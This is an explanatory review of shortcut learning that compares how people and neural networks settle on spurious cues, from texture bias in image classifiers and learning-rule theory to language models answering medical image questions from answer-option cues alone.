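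On this test, a standard ResNet-50 was about equally good at recognising texture and shape. Texture accounted for 49% of its combined sensitivity to the two cues, compared with 77% on the original pictures. But the 49% figure depends on which categories the researchers chose, and a network that recognises both cues equally well when each appears alone might still favour one when they conflict.

CNNs use both texture and shape to recognise objects, so the claim that they use texture instead of shape has not held up. The balance between the two changes with the pictures, the training and the way researchers calculate the score. But standard CNNs do depend on texture more than people do, and they perform much worse than people when shape is disrupted.

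### Whole shapes and shading

A network might rely on the shape of an ear or a paw and ignore how the parts fit together. Doshi and colleagues tested this with visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A learner has to use the arrangement of the pieces to tell the pictures apart.

The test had 72 pairs showing nine kinds of animal, and a network got a pair right only if it named both animals. Guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81. ResNet-50 got 16.7% of the pairs right, while the best networks did almost as well as people. Of two networks with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, one that had trained on labelled pictures scored 23.6%, and SigLIP, which had trained on pictures paired with text, scored 77.8%.

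Training on repainted pictures raised shape bias a lot but barely changed the anagram score. This training seems to teach networks to ignore texture more than to use whole shapes. The anagram score also correlated more strongly than shape bias with how well networks ignored misleading backgrounds (0.76 versus 0.32).

An object's outline shows only part of its shape, and shading shows how its surface curves. The repainting program can't separate shading from texture, so *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (Cutler, Baumel and colleagues, 2026) used computer models of 100 objects instead. The researchers covered each object with textures from other categories and made pictures with and without shading, all on a black background.

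Five networks had an average shape bias of 56% without shading and 70% with it. Even the standard ResNet-50 favoured shape, perhaps partly because the texture no longer filled the background. But people named the shapes far more accurately, at 87% without shading and 92% with it, compared with network averages of 35% and about 45%. Only the people had instructions to judge by shape, but this can't explain the gap, because without shading the networks named either the shape or the texture in only about 61% of pictures.

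Shading also seemed to help people and networks in different ways. People recognized objects equally well with and without it from usual angles, but from unusual angles it raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. The networks gained more at usual angles (12 points) than at unusual ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues suggest that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern that resembles their training pictures.

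### A simulated infancy

People and networks learn to see under very different conditions. A newborn's vision is blurred, with little colour and poor sensitivity to contrast, and it takes years to mature. A network usually gets sharp, colourful pictures from the start.

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) gave networks a simplified version of human visual development from birth to age 25. They used measurements of people's eyesight at different ages to decide how much to blur each picture, how much colour to remove and which faint patterns to delete. In one version, each pass through the training pictures represented two months of life. All the test pictures were sharp and in full colour.

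An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 34%. The developmental training raised this to between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings. The version with a 70% shape bias was slightly more accurate at ordinary recognition than the standard network (65% against 63%), while a version with an 83% bias was about four points less accurate. Children aged four to six have a shape bias of about 88%.

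Sensitivity to contrast mattered most. In a smaller experiment, simulating only the development of contrast sensitivity produced a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone and 34% for ordinary training. Faint patterns tend to be texture, while strong contrasts tend to mark the outlines of objects, so removing the faint patterns leaves mainly shape. The order of training also mattered, because networks that saw the same range of degraded pictures in random order ended up with a lower shape bias.

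These scores come from the disputed cue-conflict pictures, and the researchers chose the settings partly by their effect on shape bias, so a separate test with shapes hidden in natural scenes is useful evidence. In that test, an ordinary ResNet-50 found 9% of the shapes, one trained on repainted pictures found 14%, and the most shape-oriented developmental version found 36%. Unlike repainting, the simulated infancy seems to have improved recognition of whole shapes as well as reducing the use of texture.

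The results show that a human-like sequence of pictures can give a network a human-like preference, but not that children acquire theirs in the same way. Lu and colleagues do mention that some children born with cataracts have lasting trouble recognising how parts fit together, even after surgery, which suggests that early visual experience matters in people too.

### New objects with two cues

If a preference for shape comes only from past data, it should weaken when new data favour a different cue. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) tested this in *Feature blindness* by teaching people and networks to sort unfamiliar objects into five categories. Each object was made of coloured patches arranged in five bars. Both the arrangement of the bars, which served as the object's shape, and a second cue predicted the category. Depending on the experiment, the second cue was the position and colour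 of one patch, the colour of one bar, the average size of the patches or the colour of the whole object.

After training, everyone saw four kinds of test picture. In the first three rows of the table, the researchers counted answers that matched the shape as correct. In the last row, they counted answers that matched the other cue.

| Test | What the picture contained | Accuracy if a learner uses only shape | Accuracy if a learner uses only the other cue |
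|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Both cues, paired as in training | High | High |
| Conflict | The shape of one category and the other cue of another | High | Low |
| Shape | The shape, without a useful second cue | High | Low |
| Non-shape | The other cue, without a coherent shape | Low | High |

When both cues predicted the category perfectly, people relied on shape in three of the four experiments. Without a coherent shape, they were right only 20–24% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In the remaining experiment, where the other cue was the colour of the whole object, 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour, but hardly anyone learned both.

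The researchers then made shape less useful. A fifth of the training pictures had no coherent shape, but all of them had the second cue. A learner who used only shape and guessed on the rest could get at most 84% right, while one who used the second cue could get everything right. People still relied on shape, and they remained at chance when tested with only the position of a patch, the colour of a bar or the size of the patches. The exception was the colour of the whole object. When that was the second cue, the number of people who relied on shape fell to 7 of 25.

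A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, by contrast, relied more on the second cue even when both cues were equally good, and almost completely on it when it was better. A network pretrained on repainted pictures gave shape more weight than the first network did when the cues were equally good, but it still relied more on the second cue when that cue was better. This was true even when the researchers let only the last of its 50 layers learn.

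People might have missed the second cue because shape distracted them. A follow-up experiment removed shape as a cue and gave each group of ten people one of the other cues. People were right 99% of the time when the cue was the colour of the whole object and 52% when it was the size of the patches, but only 21% when it was the colour of one bar and 17% when it was the position of one patch. The network learned all four cues.

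In another follow-up, the researchers told people which kind of cue to look for and showed them two examples. They also displayed each picture for three seconds instead of one and offered a larger bonus. People were still at chance with the single bar and the single patch. In a separate test, people could point to where a patch had been, so they were able to see it. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the task overloaded people's memory. To learn which colour goes with which category, a person has to remember the colours of all five bars and compare them across many pictures.

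The comparison is somewhat uneven because people saw a few hundred training pictures, while the network went through 2,000 repeatedly until it stopped improving. Malhotra and colleagues accept that some people might switch to a better cue with much more practice, at least for patch size. Experts learn subtle local signs over years of work, so the experiment is better evidence of what people look for first than of what they can eventually learn.

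### Is the difference in the data or in the learner?

Training data strongly affect which cues networks use. Training on repainted pictures and training that simulated infancy both changed which cues the same kind of network relied on. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on pictures from different fields, and found that it relied most on local shape in everyday photographs, more on colour in medical images, and more on texture in aerial and satellite images.

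But networks also have preferences that the data don't explain, as with the stars and moons. Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, trained networks on simple pictures in which shape and either colour or texture each predicted the answer perfectly. Four standard networks learned the colour or texture and did no better than chance when only shape was available. Small convolutional networks did much the same, although they learned shape almost perfectly when it was the only cue in training. One small network, in which neighbouring parts of the picture competed for influence, learned a good deal about shape from the same pictures.

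People and networks also differ in how easily they change which cue they prefer. Cutler and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network on pictures in which texture was useless, and it then named at least 95% of the shaded shapes correctly. The test used the same 100 objects as the training, so the network might do worse on new ones. Still, it must already have extracted much of the information about shape but given it too little weight. In the experiment by Malhotra and colleagues, retraining the last layer instead made a network rely less on shape. Networks seem to keep several cues available and reweight them quickly when new data favour a different one, whereas the people in that experiment mostly did not.

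The human preference may still come originally from data, since people have spent their lives in a world where shape reliably indicates what things are. Different experience could then explain why people favour shape, but something about the learner would explain why they keep favouring it when another cue works better. Giving the developmental networks the coloured-patch task would be a good test of this. If they kept using shape, the right early experience might be enough to make a preference last.

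A lasting preference for shape protects people when textures change, but it can also make them miss a valid cue. In the coloured-patch task, people relied on a cue that was missing from a fifth of the pictures and overlooked one that was always right. They were told the correct answer after every training picture, so missing feedback can't explain their mistake as it did the beekeepers'.

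## Why does a learner settle on the wrong cue?

The people in the coloured-patch task and the network that sorted stars from moons mostly learned one of two valid cues and missed the other. Part of the cause must be how a learner divides credit between cues that occur together.

### Cues that share one error

Ivan Pavlov found that if a strong and a weak stimulus always came together before food, a dog later responded to the strong one but hardly at all to the weak one. Dogs responded well to the weak stimulus when it alone had been paired with food. Psychologists call this effect overshadowing.

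In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a learning rule that predicts it. Each cue has a strength *V*, which is how much the learner expects the outcome on the basis of that cue. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes:

change in *V*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ × *β* × (*λ* − *V*total)

Here *λ* is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't, *V*total is the summed strength of all the cues present, *α*ᵢ is how noticeable cue *i* is, and *β* is a learning rate.

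The part in brackets is the prediction error, which all the cues share. Once they jointly predict the outcome, the error is zero and learning stops, whichever cue contributed most to the prediction. If two cues always occur together and start at zero strength, their strengths grow in the ratio *α*₁ to *α*₂, so the first ends up with *α*₁/(*α*₁ + *α*₂) of the total, though either would have reached full strength alone.

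A linear unit, the simplest kind of artificial unit, also follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule. It multiplies each input *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds the results. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. If the loss is half the squared difference between the right answer *y* and the output, each weight changes by *η* × *x*ᵢ × (*y* − output), where *η* is the step size. A cue's contribution to the output is *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, so it changes by *η* × *x*ᵢ² × (*y* − output). This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with *αβ* equal to *ηx*ᵢ².

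Suppose the answer is always +1 or −1 and two cues predict it perfectly. The strong cue is +2 or −2, and the weak one is +1 or −1. Training with a step size of 0.1 goes as follows.

| Trial | Error before the trial | Strong cue's contribution afterwards | Weak cue's contribution afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.175 |
| After many trials | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

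The strong cue has four times the influence of the weak one because the rule squares the inputs. If the strong cue reverses in a new setting, the unit's output for a case whose answer is +1 becomes −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, which is wrong. The weak cue alone would have given +0.2, which is weak but correct.

The order in which cues are learned also matters. If a unit first trains on the strong cue alone, no error is left when the weak cue is added, so the weak cue gains no weight. Psychologists call this blocking.

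Exceptions to the strong cue change the long-run result. If the weak cue is always right and the strong one is right in 95% of cases, only a unit that relies entirely on the weak cue makes no errors. Gradient descent will eventually find that solution, but it favours the strong cue at first. With a step size of 0.01, the average unit gives the wrong answer when the cues conflict until it has seen about 300 cases. If the strong cue is right 99% of the time, this takes nearly 1,500 cases. The shortcut lasts longer when exceptions are rarer because they are the only evidence against the strong cue.

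### Where people depart from the rule

The rule changes only the weights of cues that are present, but people also revise their judgments of absent ones. In an experiment by David Shanks (1985), people learned that two possible causes together produced an effect, and then that one of them produced it alone. They then lowered their rating of the other cause, although it had not appeared again.

Reasoning also seems to play a part. Lovibond and colleagues (2003) found stronger blocking in people who had reason to think that two causes together have a larger effect than one. If adding a second cause doesn't change the effect, these people can infer that the second cause does nothing, a step that the Rescorla-Wagner rule does not include.

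In the coloured-patch task, a learner with cue strengths of 0.8 and 0.2 should still do better than chance with only the weaker cue, but most people were at chance. They seem to have chosen one cue to attend to instead of dividing the credit between the two.

An additive rule also can't learn an answer that depends on a combination of features. Suppose a bee is dangerous if it has exactly one of two features. Neither feature predicts danger on its own, so no pair of strengths gives the right answers. People can learn this rule, called exclusive-or (XOR), and so can networks with a hidden layer, a set of units between the inputs and the output.

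### Simple cues come first

A network with hidden layers can use complicated cues, but it won't necessarily do so. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. The simplest cue needs one threshold, with high values meaning one category and low values the other. For a more complex cue, the categories alternate in five or seven bands along the scale.

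Researchers trained networks on data with one simple cue and up to 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the answer perfectly. Scrambling the values of all 249 complex cues had no effect on the trained network's performance, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. But when the simple cue was missing from the data, networks learned to use the complex ones and got everything right.

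Networks also relied on the simple cue when it was less accurate. In another dataset, the simple cue could give at most 95% accuracy, while each seven-band cue could give 100%. Networks of six sizes all scored about 95% on new cases, and about 50% when the researchers scrambled the simple cue. They got more than 98% of the training cases right, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions, as the Waterbirds network did. Psychologists and computer scientists call this simplicity bias, the tendency to learn a simple rule first and keep it even when a more complex one fits better.

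These datasets were artificial because it is hard to say what counts as a feature in ordinary data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues later gave a general definition and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

Colour is often the simple cue in images. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained three kinds of network on drawings in which several cues, such as colour, shape and size, predicted the label equally well. All three preferred colour, and two ignored the other cues. On photographs of faces, the networks tended to rely on ethnicity more than on gender or age, probably because of skin colour.

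Scimeca and colleagues explain this by the number of weight combinations that produce each kind of rule. Far more combinations produce simple rules than complicated ones, and a rule based on colour is simple in the sense that it has a short description. A network that fits the training data is therefore likely to use a simple rule. This explanation does not involve the speed of learning. If it were the whole explanation, picking at random among all the networks that fit the data would also favour colour. Overshadowing, by contrast, depends on gradual learning. Both explanations may be true at once.

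### How a strong cue starves the others

Networks that classify usually train on the logarithmic loss described earlier, also called cross-entropy. With this loss, each case affects the weights in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Before training, *p* is about 0.5 when there are two labels. If a shortcut raises *p* to 0.98, 1 − *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.02, and the case has 1/25 as much influence on all the weights, including those the network could have used to detect the core cue.

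*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this "gradient starvation", referring to common features that slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined it more generally. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in very wide networks when two features of unequal strength are linked in the data. It also happens in the linear unit, where raising the strong cue's input from 2 to 3 would reduce the weak cue's contribution from 0.2 to 0.1.

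Their simplest demonstration used points on a plane in two curved, interlocking groups. A network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. The researchers then moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line could barely separate them. The network now used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training and several standard adjustments made no difference.

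Another experiment tested the cause more directly. A network had to sort handwritten digits into low and high. Colour predicted the label in training but usually indicated the wrong one in the test. An ordinary network got 23.7% of the test right. When the researchers penalised large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that its errors vanish, it got 68.4%. Because some labels were wrong, even a perfect learner could get only 75%. On blank coloured pictures, both networks followed colour and were right only 9.4% of the time. The penalty therefore let the network learn the shapes of the digits as well as colour. Because the researchers tuned the penalty on the test setting, the result is better evidence about the cause than about how well the penalty would work in practice.

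Pezeshki and colleagues give the example of a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can fit the book perfectly by learning to follow the arrows. The book still contains all the information about how to play, but once the network makes no errors, nothing pushes it to learn more.

### Strength, validity and frequency

In these examples, networks favour cues that are strong or simple. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* treats both as forms of availability and varies them separately from predictivity, its term for cue validity. The researchers made data with a core cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right less often but had a larger input. They compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. This comparison matters because it is sensible to use a partly valid cue to some extent.

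Networks with hidden layers relied on the shortcut too much, for example when it was right 85% of the time and its input was 64 times as large as the core cue's. Deeper networks did this more. Linear models showed almost no excess reliance, because the cues often disagreed and a linear model can correct for a small input by giving it a large weight. The linear unit in the earlier example did give its strong cue 0.8 of the output, but its two cues never disagreed, so the data gave no reason to prefer any particular division.

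However, a linear model can still rely on a shortcut when a perfect cue is available. The one that Puli and colleagues trained with the logarithmic loss did so, and its noise features allowed it to fit the examples that the shortcut got wrong.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* derives an approximate formula for the trade-off between a cue's validity and the size of its input in networks with one hidden layer. Such a network relies more on the cue with the larger value of *a* × *μ*, where *a* is the size of the input and *μ* is a measure of validity. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of 1.04. The network should therefore rely more on the less valid cue if that cue's input is more than about 1.24 times as large. The formula predicts only which cue the network relies on more, not by how much, and it assumes a very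 wide network and little variation within each category.

In a photograph, the size of a cue's input depends partly on how much of the picture the cue covers. The researchers showed a network pictures of a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape predicted the label. When both colours predicted it equally well, the network relied more on the larger shape. Networks may rely on backgrounds for the same reason, since a background usually covers more of a picture than the object does. In the Waterbirds pictures, removing patches of the background or removing its colour made networks better at recognising birds in front of the wrong scenery.

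How common a cue is also matters. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks trained on clustered data, such as images of waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The networks learned the features of large clusters faster and still relied on them more after training. Suppose one cluster contains 95% of the cases and another 5%, their centres lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin, and the variance in each direction is 1. Their formula then gives an output of 0.49 for a typical case from the large cluster and 0.05 for one from the small cluster. Without variation within the clusters, both outputs would be 1.

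This is the best a linear model can do on such data under a squared-error loss, so it isn't a bias as *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* defines the term. It also persists when a penalty keeps the network from becoming too confident. Lim and colleagues therefore argue that overconfidence can't be the only major cause of shortcuts.

### A proof that the shortcut comes first

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives the clearest account, in the form of a proof, of how a shortcut suppresses a core cue. Every input in its data is +1 or −1. The core cue is whether the first two inputs are the same or different (the XOR rule), which always determines the answer. The shortcut is a third input that matches the answer in almost every case, and the remaining inputs are noise. The network has one hidden layer and trains by gradient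 descent on small batches of new examples.

At first all the weights are tiny, and the network's responses to both cues grow by a constant factor per step. The third input, the spurious cue, predicts the answer on its own, while XOR requires a unit to combine two inputs that are useless separately. The spurious cue therefore gets a head start, which increases with the square root of the number of inputs. The network's answers soon depend almost entirely on that cue.

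Since that cue is nearly always right, the network's errors on most cases then shrink towards zero, and so does the signal it could use to learn XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on cases where the spurious cue is right and 0% on cases where it is wrong. This happens even when the network has about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the spurious cue.

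The proof assumes that exceptions become rarer as the number of inputs grows. In simulations where exceptions were common enough, networks eventually learned XOR. Some hidden units then responded to XOR and others to the spurious cue, which the network never fully unlearned.

A simplified equation for a single unit shows how exceptions help. The spurious cue's influence levels off once the unit's confidence in it matches its validity. The response to XOR then grows at a rate of 2*q*(1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*)/*q*), where *q* is the share of exceptions. The rate is 0.44 if 20% of cases are exceptions and 0.09 if 1% are, so the network learns the core cue about five times as slowly at 1%. The linear unit also took about five times as long when exceptions fell from 5% to 1%.

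Larger image networks show signs of both learning the spurious cue and losing the core one. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained pairs of networks in which some layers learned from pictures with a spurious cue and others from pictures without it. No single group of layers accounted for the loss of accuracy. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious cue, and later layers by failing to preserve the core cue. But retraining only the last layer was enough to recover shape in the experiment by Cutler and colleagues, so the core cue may often be only partly lost.

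### People and networks with the same exceptions

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared people and networks directly in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*. They asked 207 people to sort eight cartoon bugs as good or bad. The bugs differed in wings, antennae and body pattern. One feature gave the right answer for six of them, and the other two were exceptions that people could recognise only by combining features. People got feedback on each of 240 trials and then took a test without feedback.

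For each person, a network with 32 hidden units trained on the same bugs in the same order. In one of the three orders, exceptions made up a quarter of every block. In another, they rose gradually from none to half, and in the third they fell from half to none. Everyone saw each bug equally often overall. The researchers then worked out which strategy best matched each learner's answers in the final test.

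| Order of training | People who used only the simple rule | Networks that did | People who learned the rule and the exceptions | Networks that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions mixed in throughout | 30.2% | 39.7% | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Exceptions added gradually | 22.2% | 19.4% | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Exceptions withdrawn gradually | 56.9% | 58.3% | 19.4% | 29.2% |

Across the three orders, about 37% of people and 39% of networks ended up using the simple rule. The rest either learned the exceptions too or used another strategy, such as guessing.

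The errors show that learners were following the rule, not just finding the exceptions hard. With exceptions mixed in throughout, people got only 44% of them right in the first block, which is worse than guessing. All 63 networks in that group also fell below chance on exceptions early in training. The simple rule is right for three bugs in four, so it isn't a spurious cue in this task. But a person who kept using it where most bugs were exceptions would usually be wrong.

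The networks resemble people partly because the researchers chose the learning rate, the amount of noise in the hidden units and the rate of random answers to match people's average accuracy in every order and block, separately for ordinary bugs and exceptions. The similar percentages are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. The benefit of adding exceptions gradually is more convincing, because it appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations of learning rate and noise the researchers tried.

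They attribute this benefit to the hidden layer. After the first block, the networks represented all eight bugs almost entirely along one dimension, the feature in the simple rule, with the exceptions on the wrong side. Features compressed away like this produce little activity, so gradient descent changes their weights slowly. Adding exceptions gradually helped the networks recover those features. The average number of dimensions they used rose only from 2.27 to 2.37, but networks that used more dimensions were considerably better at exceptions (a correlation of 0.70).

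A second experiment tested this explanation on 1,027 people and their matching networks. Before the main task, half learned to sort different bugs by a single feature and half learned an XOR rule, which requires attention to two features. The researchers kept the networks' learning rate and noise from the first experiment and refitted only the rate of random answers. After the single-feature task, the networks represented the bugs in about one dimension, compared with nearly three after XOR.

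Learners whose first task was simpler benefited more from the gradual order, as expected if they had more to unlearn. Among people who started with a single feature, the gradual order raised the share who mastered the exceptions by the last block from 41.7% to 78.8%. Among those who started with XOR, the share rose from 51.4% to 73.4%. The networks showed the same difference, but it disappeared when the researchers prevented the hidden layer from changing, so compression causes part of the effect in networks.

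The researchers couldn't observe compression in people, so they used reaction times to measure attention. People slow down when a feature they are attending to changes from one trial to the next. Those who attended most to the single relevant feature in the first task benefited most from the gradual order in the second. This fits the explanation, but it is evidence about attention, which people may narrow by a process quite different from compression. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that people and networks behave similarly than that they share a mechanism.

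The harm from withdrawing exceptions may also have a simpler cause. When the networks trained on one more block with the usual mix, the disadvantage vanished, so those networks had mostly lacked recent practice with exceptions. Most of the benefit from gradually adding exceptions remained after the extra block. People didn't get this extra block.

An early preference can last even in people who later learn the full rule. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, taught 87 people a similar task and then tested them on insects with one feature hidden. In a version where any of three features could serve as a first simple rule, 20 people did better than such a rule allows. The more a person in this group had relied on a feature during learning, the more they relied on it for the incomplete insects. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people return to their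 first rule when a case is unfamiliar.

Image networks can quickly lose the benefit of early training in which a spurious cue was unreliable. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) added artificial textures to photographs of ten kinds of object. When texture predicted the object no better than chance early in training, networks later classified 30.5% of pictures with conflicting cues correctly, compared with 8.8% when texture had been right 75% of the time. The researchers then trained both groups of networks on pictures in which texture was a very reliable cue. After one pass through these pictures, the first group's score fell from 30.5% to 4.7%, and after 48 passes it was zero.

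Degrading the early pictures did not help if texture still predicted the label. This may be consistent with the benefits of a simulated infancy, because that training removed faint patterns and so probably made texture a less useful cue.

### Answers tuned to the usual questions

A learner can also go wrong by giving a quick answer that suits the questions it usually gets. Suppose a test detects a disease in 90% of patients who have it and gives a false alarm in 10% of those who don't. A positive result means a 90% chance of disease in a clinic where half the patients are ill, but only about an 8% chance in a population where 1% are ill. A doctor who has learned in the clinic that a positive result nearly always means disease will be badly wrong where the disease is rare, unless they stop to work out the new figure.

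Computer scientists call using a learned mapping from questions to answers amortised inference, because the effort of learning the mapping is spread over many later answers. In *A Theory of Learning to Infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) propose that people judge probabilities partly in this way. Because the mapping has limited capacity, learning makes it accurate for common questions but less accurate for rare ones. This could explain why people give too little weight to how common something is in some experiments, and too little weight to new evidence in others. In their own experiment, changing the questions people practised on changed which of these two mistakes people made.

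An ordinary image classifier uses only amortised inference, since it applies the same fixed weights to every picture. If people also often answer from a learned mapping, amortised inference would be a cause of failure common to both. It would also explain why someone who knows better can still rely on a shortcut, because their quick answer comes from the mapping rather than from what they could work out. People should then make fewer such errors when they have the time and a reason to work out the answer.

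In the experiment that Bordalo describes, people kept neglecting a disease's rarity for up to 200 rounds. This is a difficulty for this theory, because a mapping tuned to those questions should have improved. Perhaps 200 rounds were too few to outweigh a lifetime of other questions, but the theory would need an account of how fast the tuning happens.

### Causes that people and networks don't share

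People start a task with a lasting preference for shape and with beliefs about what the cues mean, such as the link the Chapmans' students made between eyes and suspicion. A network that starts with random weights has no such beliefs. Its design and training make it tend to learn large or simple features, which can include cues that people would never consider, such as the location of a star in a picture.

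People also choose which features to look at. In the second experiment with the bugs, attention to the relevant feature increased during the single-feature task, while attention to the other two fell. This saves effort, but a person who ignores a feature may not notice when it becomes useful. Rubruck and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who had learned that colour was irrelevant went through hundreds of trials without realising that it now predicted the answer perfectly. A network can also learn to give a feature almost no weight, but it still receives that feature with every case.

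People and networks also differ in how many examples they see. If a cue is right 95% of the time, a person who sees 20 cases has a 36% chance of meeting no exceptions, and so having no reason to doubt the cue. A resemblance to a single earlier patient misled the residents who misread electrocardiograms. A network usually trains on thousands of examples, so it will almost certainly meet exceptions to such a cue.

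People also influence which cases they see, and in the learning traps they avoided the ones that could have corrected them. A network trained on a fixed set of pictures processes all of them on every pass, including the ones it gets wrong. But this repetition may not be enough, since the Waterbirds network learned every exception in its training set and still failed on many new exceptions.

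## Do current language models and agents learn spurious cues?

A language model is a large neural network that learns to predict the next word in a collection of text. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks, and many models also accept pictures. Because the training data come from so many sources, a quirk of one source, such as one hospital's markings, should affect these models less than it affects a small image classifier. But some quirks, such as those in exam questions, recur across many sources, and the later stages of training can add new ones.

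### Medical questions without the picture

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals. Each question described a patient and came with one or more images, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 got 81% right with the images and 68% without them. On questions from *JAMA*, its accuracy was less than four percentage points lower without the images.

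A doctor could also answer some of these questions from the description alone. Gu and colleagues therefore picked 175 NEJM questions for which clinicians agreed the image was necessary. Guessing would get 20% of these right. A similar study, *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, 2025), replaced the images in 60 questions from an Italian medical exam with a blank picture.

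| Model and release date | Questions | Right with the image | Right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 175 from NEJM | 66% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 175 from NEJM | 67% | 37% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 175 from NEJM | 62% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini (August 2025) | 60 from Italy | 88% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 60 from Italy | 83% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 60 from Italy | 84% | 81% |

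Without images, the older GPT-4o scored much lower than these models, getting 3% on the NEJM questions and 55% on the Italian ones, largely because it refused to answer. Refusing is the better response when the necessary image is missing, although it lowers the score.

The models probably scored high on the Italian questions because the text reveals so much. One question about a skin growth describes its size, colour, texture and margins, and says that the patient has several others like it. The NEJM questions contain less text, and some ask little more than what the diagnosis is, so the models' advantage there must have come from the answer options or from memory.

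Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 38% to 20% when all four wrong options were replaced, so the original set had helped it find the right answer. The exam's writers may choose wrong options in a way that reveals the right one. Or GPT-5 may have been trained on these questions, many of which are available online, and learned which answer goes with each set of options. Shuffling the options also lowered the scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, but only by 7 to 11 questions out of 175, so part of the drop may be due to chance.

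In another test, "Unknown" replaced one of the wrong options. A cautious model would have chosen it when the image was missing, but the models' accuracy rose by 5 to 8 points, about what one would expect if they ruled out "Unknown" and guessed among the other four.

### Long answers and words like "always"

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced some of these cues to the wording of the answer options. They examined 7,706 questions from six medical collections and tested 13 configurations of publicly downloadable models. The models averaged 63% with the full questions, 54% without the images and 30% with only the answer options.

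Exam writers have long known that students can use such cues. The correct option is often the longest because the writer has to make it precise. Wrong options often contain words like "always" or "never", which make them easy to rule out. Sometimes only the correct option specifies a location or a direction.

To test whether models use these cues, Wang and colleagues edited the options so that the correct one no longer stood out. They kept the image, the question and the correct answer the same.

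| Cue removed | Edited questions | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option longer or more specific | 306 | −6.6 points |
| Only the correct option names a place, direction or similar detail | 101 | −4.8 points |
| Wrong options with words like "always" | 101 | −3.5 points |

After the edits for length, the models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited ones 2.9 points less often. If the edits had only made the questions harder in general, the extra errors should have spread over all the wrong options. The edits therefore drew the models towards the edited options. However, a longer, more detailed wrong option may also be more medically plausible. Reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled edits to be medically valid, which rules out gross mistakes but not a slight gain in plausibility.

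Wang and colleagues then assembled 1,000 questions with fewer such cues, also called MedQA-MM. The models' accuracy on this set is 5.2% without images and 12.3% with only the options. The 5.2% is suspiciously low, because removing every cue should only reduce accuracy to the level of guessing, which is 20% for the many questions that come from a collection with five options each.

The likely reason is that the researchers selected questions partly by how difficult they were and how much they depended on the image. If a random guesser answers 1,000 five-option questions and you keep only the 800 or so it gets wrong, its recorded score on those is zero, even though the questions haven't changed. The new set is probably better than the old ones, but the 5.2% exaggerates the improvement. Questions that played no part in the selection would give a fairer figure.

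### A faulty test or a faulty model?

If a model can answer an image question without the image, the test is faulty whether or not the model uses the image when given it, because the test gives credit for a skill it hasn't measured. Comparing scores can then favour the model that is better at exploiting the answer options, just as a test in the learning setting favoured the background learner over the shape learner.

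GPT-5 does use images, since its accuracy on the NEJM questions that needed an image rose from 38% to 66% when it had one. Guessing well without the image doesn't by itself show a fault in the model, because a person who can read X-rays may also guess well without the X-ray. The results from the edited options are better evidence of a fault in the models, because their accuracy fell even though they still had the images.

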